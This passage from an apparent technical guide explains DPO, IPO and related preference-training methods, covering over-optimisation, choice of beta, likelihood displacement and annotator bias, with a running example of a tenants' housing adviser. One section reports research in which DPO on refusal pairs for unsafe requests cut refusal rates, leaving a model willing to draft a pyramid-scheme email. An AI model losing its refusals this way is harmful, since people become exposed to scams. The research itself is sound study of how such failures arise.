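Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left((g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

As in DPO, $g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}$ is the change in the log-probability gap, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The target change is 5 at τ = 0.1 and 50 at τ = 0.01. If the gap moves farther than the target, the loss pulls it back.

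If the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers and one of them always wins, the winner's final probability under IPO is 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. Under DPO, it is 100% at all three values.

With only one verdict per pair, IPO still treats an 80% preference the same as a unanimous one. If the dataset held many verdicts on a pair, split 80 to 20, the targets of $+1/(2\tau)$ and $-1/(2\tau)$ would average $0.3/\tau$. With one verdict the target is $0.5/\tau$, which is two thirds too high. This error is much smaller than DPO's, which has no limit.

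DPO also treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) addresses this with the loss $-\log\sigma(z - \Delta)$, where $z$ is the margin and the offset $\Delta$ grows with the difference in quality between the two answers. In the paper's summarisation experiment, people had rated summaries on a seven-point scale, and the offset was the logarithm of the difference in scores. The offset is 0 for summaries one point apart, which gives ordinary DPO, and 1.79 for summaries six points apart, so their margin must be 1.79 larger to reach the same loss.

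The tenants' developer could easily add such scores, but they would not prevent overfitting. The loss would still keep falling as the margin grows, without ever reaching a minimum, and a positive offset makes a pair's influence last longer. At a margin of 2, a pair with an offset of 1.79 has nearly four times as much influence as in ordinary DPO.

Amini and colleagues report that the offset helps most when pairs are few, but even their small datasets had thousands of pairs. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text and looked for the best trade-offs between low toxicity and low KL divergence. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset method produced all the best trade-offs and cut toxicity almost in half, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the offset method produced 57% of the best trade-offs. In a second experiment, on positive film reviews, the smallest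 dataset had 5,000 pairs.

### What a separate reward model changes

In theory, a reward model trained on one verdict per pair should also end up with infinite reward gaps. In practice it doesn't, because developers regularise it and stop training. Azar and colleagues argue that this incomplete fit protects classic RLHF. When the gap is finite, β can again limit how far training shifts the odds between the two answers. If the reward gap settles at 3, for example, a β of 1 cuts the odds of the rejected answer by a factor of 20, while a β of 3 cuts them by a factor of only 2.7.

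The protection comes from how people train reward models, not from the objective. Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and classic RLHF have the same best model whenever the best reward is finite. Stopping a DPO run early also keeps its margins finite.

Early stopping doesn't remove a second difference between DPO and classic RLHF. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), every solution of classic RLHF is also a solution of DPO, but DPO has others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. They are equally likely when each has half the probability, but they can also be equally likely when C has practically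 all of it. In classic RLHF, the KL penalty would discourage such a shift to C.

They then trained a small network on an artificial task with a single preference, to exaggerate the shortage of data. DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, some of it taken from the chosen sequence. IPO's target didn't prevent this shift, because it only fixes the gap between the two answers in a pair. Repeated DPO runs also gave noticeably different results.

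None of this is a good reason for the tenants' developer to train a reward model instead. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that 250 pairs may be too few for a reward model to learn much, and regularisation doesn't help if the model can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### When quality peaks

The most detailed measurements of over-optimisation in DPO are from 2024 and used models that are now old. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and made one pass over 92,000 pairs. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with summaries from the dataset.

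With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. Most runs with a weak KL constraint peaked within the first quarter of the pass, after at most 23,000 pairs and about 180 updates. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately. The largest model degraded less, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation.

A formula that Gao and colleagues had found for classic RLHF also fitted these results:

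$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

$R$ is the quality of the answers, measured here by win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks where $\ln d = a/b - 1$ and declines after that. A developer has to estimate the constants from finished runs, so can't use the formula to decide in advance where to stop.

These models never saw a pair twice, so repetition can't have caused their decline. Azar and colleagues' argument doesn't fully explain the results either, because SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO even though its loss stops rewarding a larger margin once a pair's margin reaches 1. The models seem to have learned a general tendency from the pairs and taken it too far. Length contributed, but correcting for it didn't stop the decline. Training on a small dataset carries this risk too, and it also risks memorisation because the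 developer will usually make several passes over the data.

More recent models also over-optimise, though not on the same schedule. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments using DPO with LoRA on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and about 61,000 pairs. The win rate against the starting model rose at first and then fell sharply, peaking within a quarter of a pass in one set of experiments and after more than one pass in the other. Neither result is a guide to how many passes to make over 250 pairs, because a full pass is then only about 16 updates if each uses 16 pairs.

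### A study that found no overfitting

However, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) conclude in *The Paradox of Preference*, published at a workshop for negative results, that DPO did not overfit and that more data did not improve its results. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on up to 5,240 conversations, using verdicts from either humans or GPT-4 Turbo. They tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. Before training, Zephyr scored 6.753.

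| Pairs | DPO, human verdicts | DPO, GPT-4 Turbo verdicts | IPO, human verdicts | IPO, GPT-4 Turbo verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,310 | 6.819 | 6.788 | 6.928 | 6.953 |
| 2,620 | 6.897 | 6.878 | 6.692 | 6.766 |
| 3,930 | 6.544 | 6.756 | 6.300 | 5.741 |
| 5,240 | 6.722 | 6.994 | 5.484 | 5.125 |

The DPO columns show no trend, but this experiment could hardly have revealed one. With all the human verdicts, DPO left the model no better than before, so any benefit from more data wouldn't be visible either. Reversing three quarters of the GPT-4 Turbo verdicts only changed the score from 6.994 to 6.984, so the test is too insensitive to show whether 5,240 pairs are better than 1,310.

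MT-Bench scores can reflect changes in the quality of preference data. When Devanathan and colleagues reversed three quarters of the verdicts in a dataset of 61,000 pairs, the score fell from 7.225 to 5.928. In one case, performance also improved with more data. On another large dataset, made from Reddit comments, DPO's score rose from 6.122 with a quarter of the data to 6.441 with all of it, although it stayed below the untrained model's.

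The comparison also doesn't separate the number of pairs from the number of updates. Every model trained for two to three passes, so the runs with more pairs had more updates, and either could explain IPO's steady decline. To separate them, the runs on smaller datasets would have needed as many updates as those on the full one.

The evidence on overfitting is weaker still. The dataset had no held-out pairs, so Devanathan and colleagues looked at training loss and MT-Bench scores at four points during each run. When they trained on human verdicts, the training loss fell to 0.031. If 80% of people agree with a typical verdict, a model that matched their preferences exactly would have a loss of 0.50. DPO therefore fitted the verdicts far more closely than human agreement justifies, as Azar and colleagues predict. Devanathan and colleagues describe this run as overfitting in their discussion,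 although they say in the abstract that there was none.

It is harder to tell whether the close fit did any harm. The four MT-Bench scores ranged from 6.638 to 6.744, all slightly below the untrained model's score. The first of the four came after at least half a pass through the data, so the experiment would have missed an earlier peak. Devanathan and colleagues suggest that their methods may not have been sensitive enough and that two to three passes may have been too few.

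The design could detect a collapse, and did so with IPO, but it could not have detected moderate overfitting by DPO. Its smallest dataset was also more than five times the size of the tenants' training set, so the results offer little reassurance to someone with 250 pairs.

### Choosing beta and deciding when to stop

In the 2024 summarisation experiments, models trained with a larger β stayed closer to the reference model. A larger β can also fix a failing run. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that, after DPO with β = 0.05, ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself. Raising β to 0.2 solved the problem. An 8-billion-parameter model did not need the change, nor did the 70-billion-parameter model when it trained on other preferences.

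Devanathan and colleagues found the opposite. They tried 11 values of β with human verdicts, and the best was 0.00625, much smaller than the usual 0.1. It raised the final MT-Bench score from 6.722 to 7.184. They conclude that tuning β reduced overfitting, partly because the training loss ended at 0.219 instead of 0.031. But the two losses aren't comparable, because the loss depends on β. At β = 0.00625, a loss of 0.219 corresponds to a change of about 225 in the log-probability gap, while at β = 0.1, a loss of 0.031 corresponds to about 35. The tuned model scored better even though it had moved more than six times as far from the reference model on the training pairs. They also presumably chose the best β using MT-Bench, the only test they used, which would have inflated its score.

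The same β also has different effects in different versions of the loss. Djuhera and colleagues used a β of 5 for seven of their eight models and 0.5 for the other, because their version divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. For answers of 100 tokens, a β of 5 there is equivalent to 0.05 in standard DPO. IPO's τ also works differently from β. At τ = 0.1, IPO stops widening the gap once it has changed by 5, while at β = 0.1 a DPO pair still has most of its influence at that point.

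A developer therefore has to try several values. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes a sensible procedure of varying β and the learning rate together and picking the combination that does best on a separate evaluation set. This is cheap with a small dataset. Devanathan and colleagues paid roughly $140 to $190 per run, so if cost is proportional to the number of pairs, a run on 250 pairs would cost less than $10.

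Early stopping takes even less compute, because one run produces all the candidates, but it is hard to decide which checkpoint to keep. *Cultivating Pluralism* chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out data, usually the one after the first pass. Barla and colleagues found that this rule does not pick the best checkpoint, and that win rates were often higher where the held-out loss was also higher. A few confident mistakes can raise the average loss while most answers are still improving. In the 2024 experiments, DPO's loss likewise had almost no relation to the quality of the summaries.

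For a small project, the held-out loss may still be a useful warning. If it rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model is becoming overconfident about pairs it hasn't seen. But the developer should save several checkpoints and read their answers to new questions before choosing one.

### A provable protection

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, has a mathematical guarantee against over-optimisation. It splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a LoRA adapter on each, producing several versions of the model. To generate an answer, PEPO adjusts the versions' probabilities to make them comparable, then uses the lowest. An answer therefore gets a low probability if only one version gives it a high one, perhaps because of an accident in that version's subset.

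In their experiments, win rates rose and then levelled off where DPO's fell. Two subsets were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for the 8-billion-parameter one. With more subsets, the 7-billion-parameter models did worse, because each version was trained on less data.

The guarantee covers only a simplified setting with a fixed list of prompts and answers, in which learning about one answer reveals nothing about another. The possible shortfall grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of answers, so for a real language model the bound is far too large to be useful. The theorem also requires many more subsets than the experiments used:

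$$L = \left\lceil \tfrac{7}{2}\,\ln\frac{|X|\,|A|^2}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

$|X|$ is the number of prompts, $|A|$ the number of possible answers to each, and δ the accepted chance of failure. Even if the tenants' adviser only had to choose between the two written answers to each of its 250 training prompts, limiting the chance of failure to 5% would require 35 subsets of about seven pairs each.

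## How can training make the chosen answer less likely?

DPO can lower the probability of the answers the developer marked as better, even while the loss falls steadily. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and that gap can widen while both fall.

In the earlier example, the reference model gave the chosen landlord answer a log-probability of −180 and the rejected one −70. Training moved them to −177 and −72, which narrowed the gap by 5. If training moved them to −190 and −85 instead, the gap would still narrow by 5, so the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.474. But the model would be about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen answer than before training.

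The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any probability that some answers lose must move to others. Here is an invented case with one-word answers.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The chosen answer was twice as likely as the rejected one and is now 30 times as likely. At β = 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.567, yet the model's most likely answer is now "Yes". If the probability that moved to "Yes" had gone to "Nope" instead, the loss would be the same and the change would hardly matter.

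The KL penalty in the derivation of DPO ought to discourage such shifts. However, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises drift only on the answers in the dataset. The best model for that objective gives every answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability. The proof assumes that some answer outside the dataset is at least as good, which is very likely when the dataset has only two answers per prompt. The proof describes ideal solutions, so it doesn't show how often real training runs reach them.

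### One prompt and one word

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of displacement. Earlier researchers had attributed it to limited model capacity, long answers, multiple training examples or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues produced it by running DPO with one-token answers on a single prompt, which quoted a statement and asked whether the model would say it. The researchers first ran SFT on 1,000 such prompts, then ran 100 DPO updates on one of them.

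Training OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 in the steepest drop. After five updates, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average.

This reversal of meaning was temporary. By the 25th update, most of the gain had moved to "no" with a space in front, which the model treats as a separate token. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" dipped during training but ended far above where it started. The well-known result that training on "No" over "Never" raises "Yes" therefore applies to an early stage of these runs. It is still a concern for small projects, because one pass over 250 pairs is only about 16 updates.

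Displacement also occurred when the two answers had opposite meanings. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", its probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". The harmful shifts came mainly from pairs with similar meanings.

Razin and colleagues explain this with the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model stores for its tokens. A token is more likely when its vector points in the same direction as the vector the model has computed from the text so far. Training on this pair moves the computed vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, presumably including negation, and what remains can point towards "Yes". In Gemma-2B, the part of this difference along the "No" vector had a length of 0.16, compared with 3.14 for the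 part at right angles to it.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Razin and colleagues' main experiment used a dataset about as small as that of the tenants' developer. They took 435 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used 85% of them, about 370, for training. Two models that already refused most such requests each wrote two answers to every request. An automatic judge ranked refusals above compliant answers, and a small reward model broke ties. Each model then trained on its own pairs for one pass, or about 12 updates.

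| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Average change in the chosen answers' log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |

These rates are for the training requests, and refusals dropped by similar amounts on held-out requests. Every preference was meant to train the model to refuse, so the drop isn't the loss of safety that can follow training on an unrelated domain.

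For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. One request was for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined in both answers, with slightly different wording and the same closing offer of other help. After DPO, it wrote the email. Training had lowered the probability of both refusals and shifted some of that probability to compliant answers.

Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labelled pairs, each containing a refusal and a compliant answer. The chosen answers became more likely and the refusal rate didn't drop. The clearer contrast may not be the only reason, because this run also used a learning rate five times lower than the main runs did. They had picked the highest rate that kept training stable for the main runs, and a lower one might have done less damage.

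### Why similar answers fall together

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises some quantity fastest. Let $a$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and $b$ the gradient of the rejected answer's. A DPO update moves the weights along $a - b$, to raise the chosen answer and lower the rejected one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one update changes the two log-probabilities by roughly

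$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,(\|a\|^2 - a \cdot b), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,(a \cdot b - \|b\|^2)$$

$C$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, β and the pair's current margin. The product $a \cdot b$ measures how much the two gradients overlap. If the answers have little in common, $a \cdot b$ is near zero, so the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls. If they are similar, lowering the rejected answer also lowers the chosen one. With $\|a\|^2 = 4$, $\|b\|^2 = 9$ and $a \cdot b = 5$, the chosen answer changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, in units of $C$, so the gap widens by 3 even though both fall.

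The chosen answer becomes less likely whenever $a \cdot b$ is greater than $\|a\|^2$. The risk comes from answers that are similar but not identical. If the answers are identical, $a$ equals $b$ and neither answer's probability changes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO has no learning signal in this case.

Razin and colleagues' similarity score, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), has the same form. It uses hidden embeddings, the vectors that the model computes from the prompt and the answer so far before it predicts each next token. Adding up these vectors over the chosen answer gives $H_w$, and over the rejected answer $H_l$:

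$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. For example, if $H_w$ is (2, 1), the score is 8 − 5 = 3 when $H_l$ is (3, 2) and 0 − 5 = −5 when $H_l$ is (−1, 2). A developer can compute the score by running the untrained model once over the pairs.

The derivation assumes that the hidden embeddings can change independently, and it replaces many coefficients with 1, although up to a third of them are not positive. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the CHES score on two public preference datasets, training three models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The higher a set's score, the more the likelihood of the chosen answers fell, and with the lowest scores it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the drops in likelihood.

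The score also rises when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, because $H_l$ is then a sum of more vectors. In the tenants' landlord pair, the chosen answer is three times as long as the rejected one, so the score is probably low.

### Filtering pairs or adding an SFT term

To repair the refusal training, Razin and colleagues divided each sum in the score by the length of the answer and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs. They compared this with a common alternative, which is to keep all the pairs and add an SFT term to the loss:

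$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The extra term directly rewards the model for making the chosen answers likely, and λ sets the term's weight. Both methods prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
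| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering gave the better result even though the chosen answers still became much less likely. Low-scoring pairs tended to contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, so the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. A fall in the chosen answers' log-probability is therefore a reason to check what the model now writes, but it doesn't prove that training did harm.

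Some of the benefit may also have come from training less. If the filtered run also made a single pass in batches of 32, it had one update instead of about 12. A run on 18 randomly chosen pairs would have separated the two explanations, but the comparison didn't include one. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

Such strict filtering makes little sense for a developer with 250 hand-written pairs, since keeping 5% would leave about 12. The developer could instead use the score to find pairs worth rewriting.

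### Lightly edited pairs

The quickest way to write a bad answer is often to copy the good one and change a few words. The tenants' developer might change only the opening of the landlord answer, from "Possibly not tomorrow" to "Definitely not tomorrow". The two answers would then be very similar, and the theory suggests that DPO may make both less likely.

Yuan and colleagues tested a simple version of this with GPT-2. The model had to say whether a social media post was positive or negative, and the two answers differed in just that word. These are the pairs for a positive post:

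| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Chosen answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Rose |
| Positive sentiment | Negative sentiment | Fell |
| Positive sentiment based on my judgement | Negative sentiment based on my judgement | Fell further |

Their theory explains the pattern word by word. Before the edit, the two texts are the same and the updates cancel out. At the edit, training makes the chosen word more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. After the edit, both answers continue with the same words, so training pushes the probability of those words up in one context and down in a nearly identical one. The theory assumes that the model gives these words a lower probability in the rejected answer. Gradients are larger for less likely words, so the downward push is stronger and the words become less likely in the chosen answer too. In the landlord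 example, the edit is the first word, so this effect can affect almost the whole chosen answer.

The experiment doesn't confirm every step of the theory. When Yuan and colleagues measured the gradients, the overlap was too small for the one-update formula to predict that the chosen answers would become less likely, but they did. They suggest that the approximation was too loose.

The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a larger model for Polish, also warns that DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, especially when the two answers barely differ. The model's developers used a version of DPO with a penalty that applies when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

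None of these studies used answers that a person wrote and then lightly edited to make them worse, so the danger for a hand-made dataset is an inference from GPT-2's fixed phrases and from pairs of machine-written refusals. Edit distance also failed as a predictor, so shared wording isn't a reliable sign of trouble in ordinary datasets, though these probably contain few pairs that differ by a single word.

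### The case for near-identical pairs

Light editing, such as changing only one sentence, also leaves fewer surface cues for a model to learn instead of the intended lesson. Two independently written answers differ in length, tone and many other ways, and a model can learn any of these differences.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this idea with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 prompts. In one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo revised the model's own answer, changing as little as possible, and the revision became the chosen answer. In another, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer from scratch. In a third, it picked the better of two answers by Llama. They trained on each dataset with DPO and with a loss of their own, APO-zero:

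$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = \sigma(r_l) - \sigma(r_w), \qquad r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the values of $r$ for the chosen and rejected answers. Each answer has its own term, and the chosen answer's term improves only when that answer becomes more likely. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two versions of a test of difficult questions.

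| Source of the chosen answer | DPO, June test | DPO, August test | APO-zero, June test | APO-zero, August test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision | −1.68 | +2.77 | +2.93 | +4.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's new answer | −6.94 | −4.40 | −2.72 | −12.02 |
| Better of two answers by Llama | +0.56 | +2.71 | +0.02 | +2.19 |

Training on revisions worked much better than training on new answers from the same strong model, which supports isolating one difference. With DPO, though, revisions were no better overall than choosing between Llama's own answers. They gave the best results only with the loss that explicitly raises the chosen answer's likelihood.

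These pairs were less alike than the edited landlord answers would be. On average, the two answers shared only 43% of their combined set of tokens. The editing also started from the model's own weak answer and improved it. A developer who instead spoils a good answer may produce a rejected answer that the model would never have written.

Later research hasn't settled how much the chosen and rejected answers should differ, and *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that recommendations conflict. *MCCE* (2025) found that DPO was more stable when the two options were structurally similar, but its main task was designing molecules, where "similar" means something different. However, one of *Olmo 3*'s preference datasets failed, and its developers suspect that strong models had written most of the answers, leaving too little meaningful contrast. According to *What Matters in Data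 for DPO?*, once the contrast is sufficient, making the rejected answer worse helps little, and the quality of the chosen answer matters more.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues against discarding similar pairs. Its method makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each change makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. The method improved on existing ones across several model families, and the changes in probability were consistent with less displacement. Small teams would find it harder to set up than an SFT term, which standard training software often includes.

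### When the fall begins

In several experiments, the chosen answer became more likely at first and less likely only later. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports this pattern for text models, and *ACPO* (2026) reports it for models that also process images. In *ACPO*, the marked decline began after about 1,000 updates. A small project may never train for that long, but a short run is not necessarily safe, because the refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment collapsed within about 12 updates.

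Repeated passes over the same pairs can make displacement worse. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on summaries of Reddit posts for four passes. Of the chosen answers that had become less likely after the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely with every later pass. The model's win rate against its starting version fell from 51.8% after one pass to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

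SquaredPO, a modified loss, strengthens the regularisation on a chosen answer as its probability falls. The win rate with this loss stayed near 51% throughout, and only 4.21% of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass continued to become less likely. Most of the damage from extra passes could therefore be avoided without changing the pairs. But SquaredPO never clearly beat the starting model, so in this experiment it prevented harm without making the summaries much better.

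## What does the model pick up from the person who wrote the pairs?

The tenants' developer chose the topics, wrote every question and both answers, and decided which answer was better. The 300 pairs therefore record the developer's tastes, blind spots and writing habits as well as housing advice. Competent advisers differ on how blunt to be or how early to suggest a lawyer, but these pairs always reflect one person's taste. They may also leave out topics the developer has no experience of, since someone who has only rented whole flats may not think of the questions a lodger would ask. The developer's writing habits, such as making the good answers longer or setting them out in bullet points, also show up in the pairs, although they have nothing to do with why the answers are good.

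The DPO loss treats the writer's taste, blind spots and writing habits in the same way as the intended lesson. The developer has to tell them apart because taste may need no correction, while blind spots need questions from other people and writing habits need rewritten answers.

### Recognising the author

The founding study in this area, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), examined language understanding rather than preferences. It covered three datasets whose examples were written by online workers. For MNLI, a worker read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither. For OpenBookQA, workers turned a scientific fact into a multiple-choice question, including the wrong options. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions connecting two everyday concepts. In each dataset, a small number of workers wrote most of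 the examples.

Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to answer questions, then trained it again with each example labeled with an identifier for the worker who wrote it. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, even though knowing who wrote a question shouldn't help anyone who understands it.

| Dataset | Examples | Workers | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier |
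|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12), but the other two are statistically significant.

BERT could also identify an example's author from the text alone. Geva and colleagues trained it to classify each example as the work of one of the dataset's five most productive workers or of someone else. On CommonsenseQA, the F1 scores for these five workers were between 0.76 and 0.91. On OpenBookQA, the score was 0.8 for the most productive worker, who had written 24% of the questions. On MNLI, all the scores were below 0.5.

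Geva and colleagues' most worrying result came from testing on new authors. They removed all the examples by five less productive workers from the training data, tested the model on those examples, and compared its accuracy with that on a random test set of the same size. They did this for five groups of workers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on the new authors' examples was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for every group. On CommonsenseQA, it was lower for two groups and higher for three. On MNLI, it ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

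Geva and colleagues tested whether some workers simply wrote harder questions. They took the most productive workers one at a time and moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that worker's examples from the test set to the training set, keeping the training set the same size. If the questions were hard in themselves, this should have made little difference. But on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for all five workers, so the model had needed to see how each of them wrote. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because that dataset is far larger and its examples are spread more evenly among workers.

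One person wrote the whole tenants' dataset, so it is an extreme case of the uneven spread of authorship that seems to cause the problem. Like the random test sets, its 50 held-out pairs share a style with the pairs the model was trained on, so they can't show whether performance drops on other people's questions.

Unlike these tasks, DPO should do little to strengthen a habit that is equally common in the chosen and rejected answers, because the habit doesn't help to tell them apart. If the developer starts every answer with "Right, so", the phrase cancels out. The risk comes from habits that are more common in one set of answers than the other. SFT on the chosen answers lacks this protection because it trains the model to imitate everything in them.

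### Later studies of annotators

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on ordinary preference pairs. The closest follow-ups concern people who label existing texts, for example as hate speech, and test whether a model predicts each person's labels better when its input identifies that person.

In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) gave each annotator a special token that the model could learn from. Scores rose on all seven datasets, by 0.4 to 9 points. For such methods, the number of labels per annotator mattered more than the number of annotators or texts.

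One of the eight datasets in *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is close to preference data, because people saw two short texts and said which was funnier. With one model, adding a learned representation of the annotator raised accuracy from 54.3% to 58.2%. Writing the annotator's identifier into the text instead, much as Geva and colleagues had done, lowered it to 52.1%. People's preferences therefore seem to contain stable personal patterns that a model can learn, though it isn't always easy for a model to use this information.

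### How often do people agree?

In published preference datasets, competent people often prefer different answers, so it can matter who judges the pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone expressed at most a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

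Zhang and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements to find their causes. The table shows the causes that accounted for at least a fifth of the cases in either dataset. A disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A question with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
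| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements therefore arise because people want different things from an answer, most often a different length, and not because someone made a mistake. But reward models trained on the majority's choices predicted about as strong a preference on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where everyone agreed.

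Training annotators may help. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test on 209 pairs in which annotators could prefer either answer or call them equal. Educated, specially trained annotators agreed with GPT-4 64% of the time, compared with 44% for members of the public. But GPT-4 can be wrong, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that the trained annotators' judgments were more accurate.

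A single annotator isn't perfectly consistent either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores the same person gave on similar prompts in two datasets, and counts a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Such gaps were routine for the typical annotator. Some may be justified, since similar prompts can still differ in ways that matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that an annotator's judgement also shifts with their state while they work. If the tenants' developer writes all the eviction pairs late at night, tiredness could affect that whole topic.

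### When the experts disagree

Professional training doesn't remove these differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language model answers to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, they used eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions.

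Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor on every scale. Jafari and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values under 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations and suicide, and least about those on attention deficit disorder.

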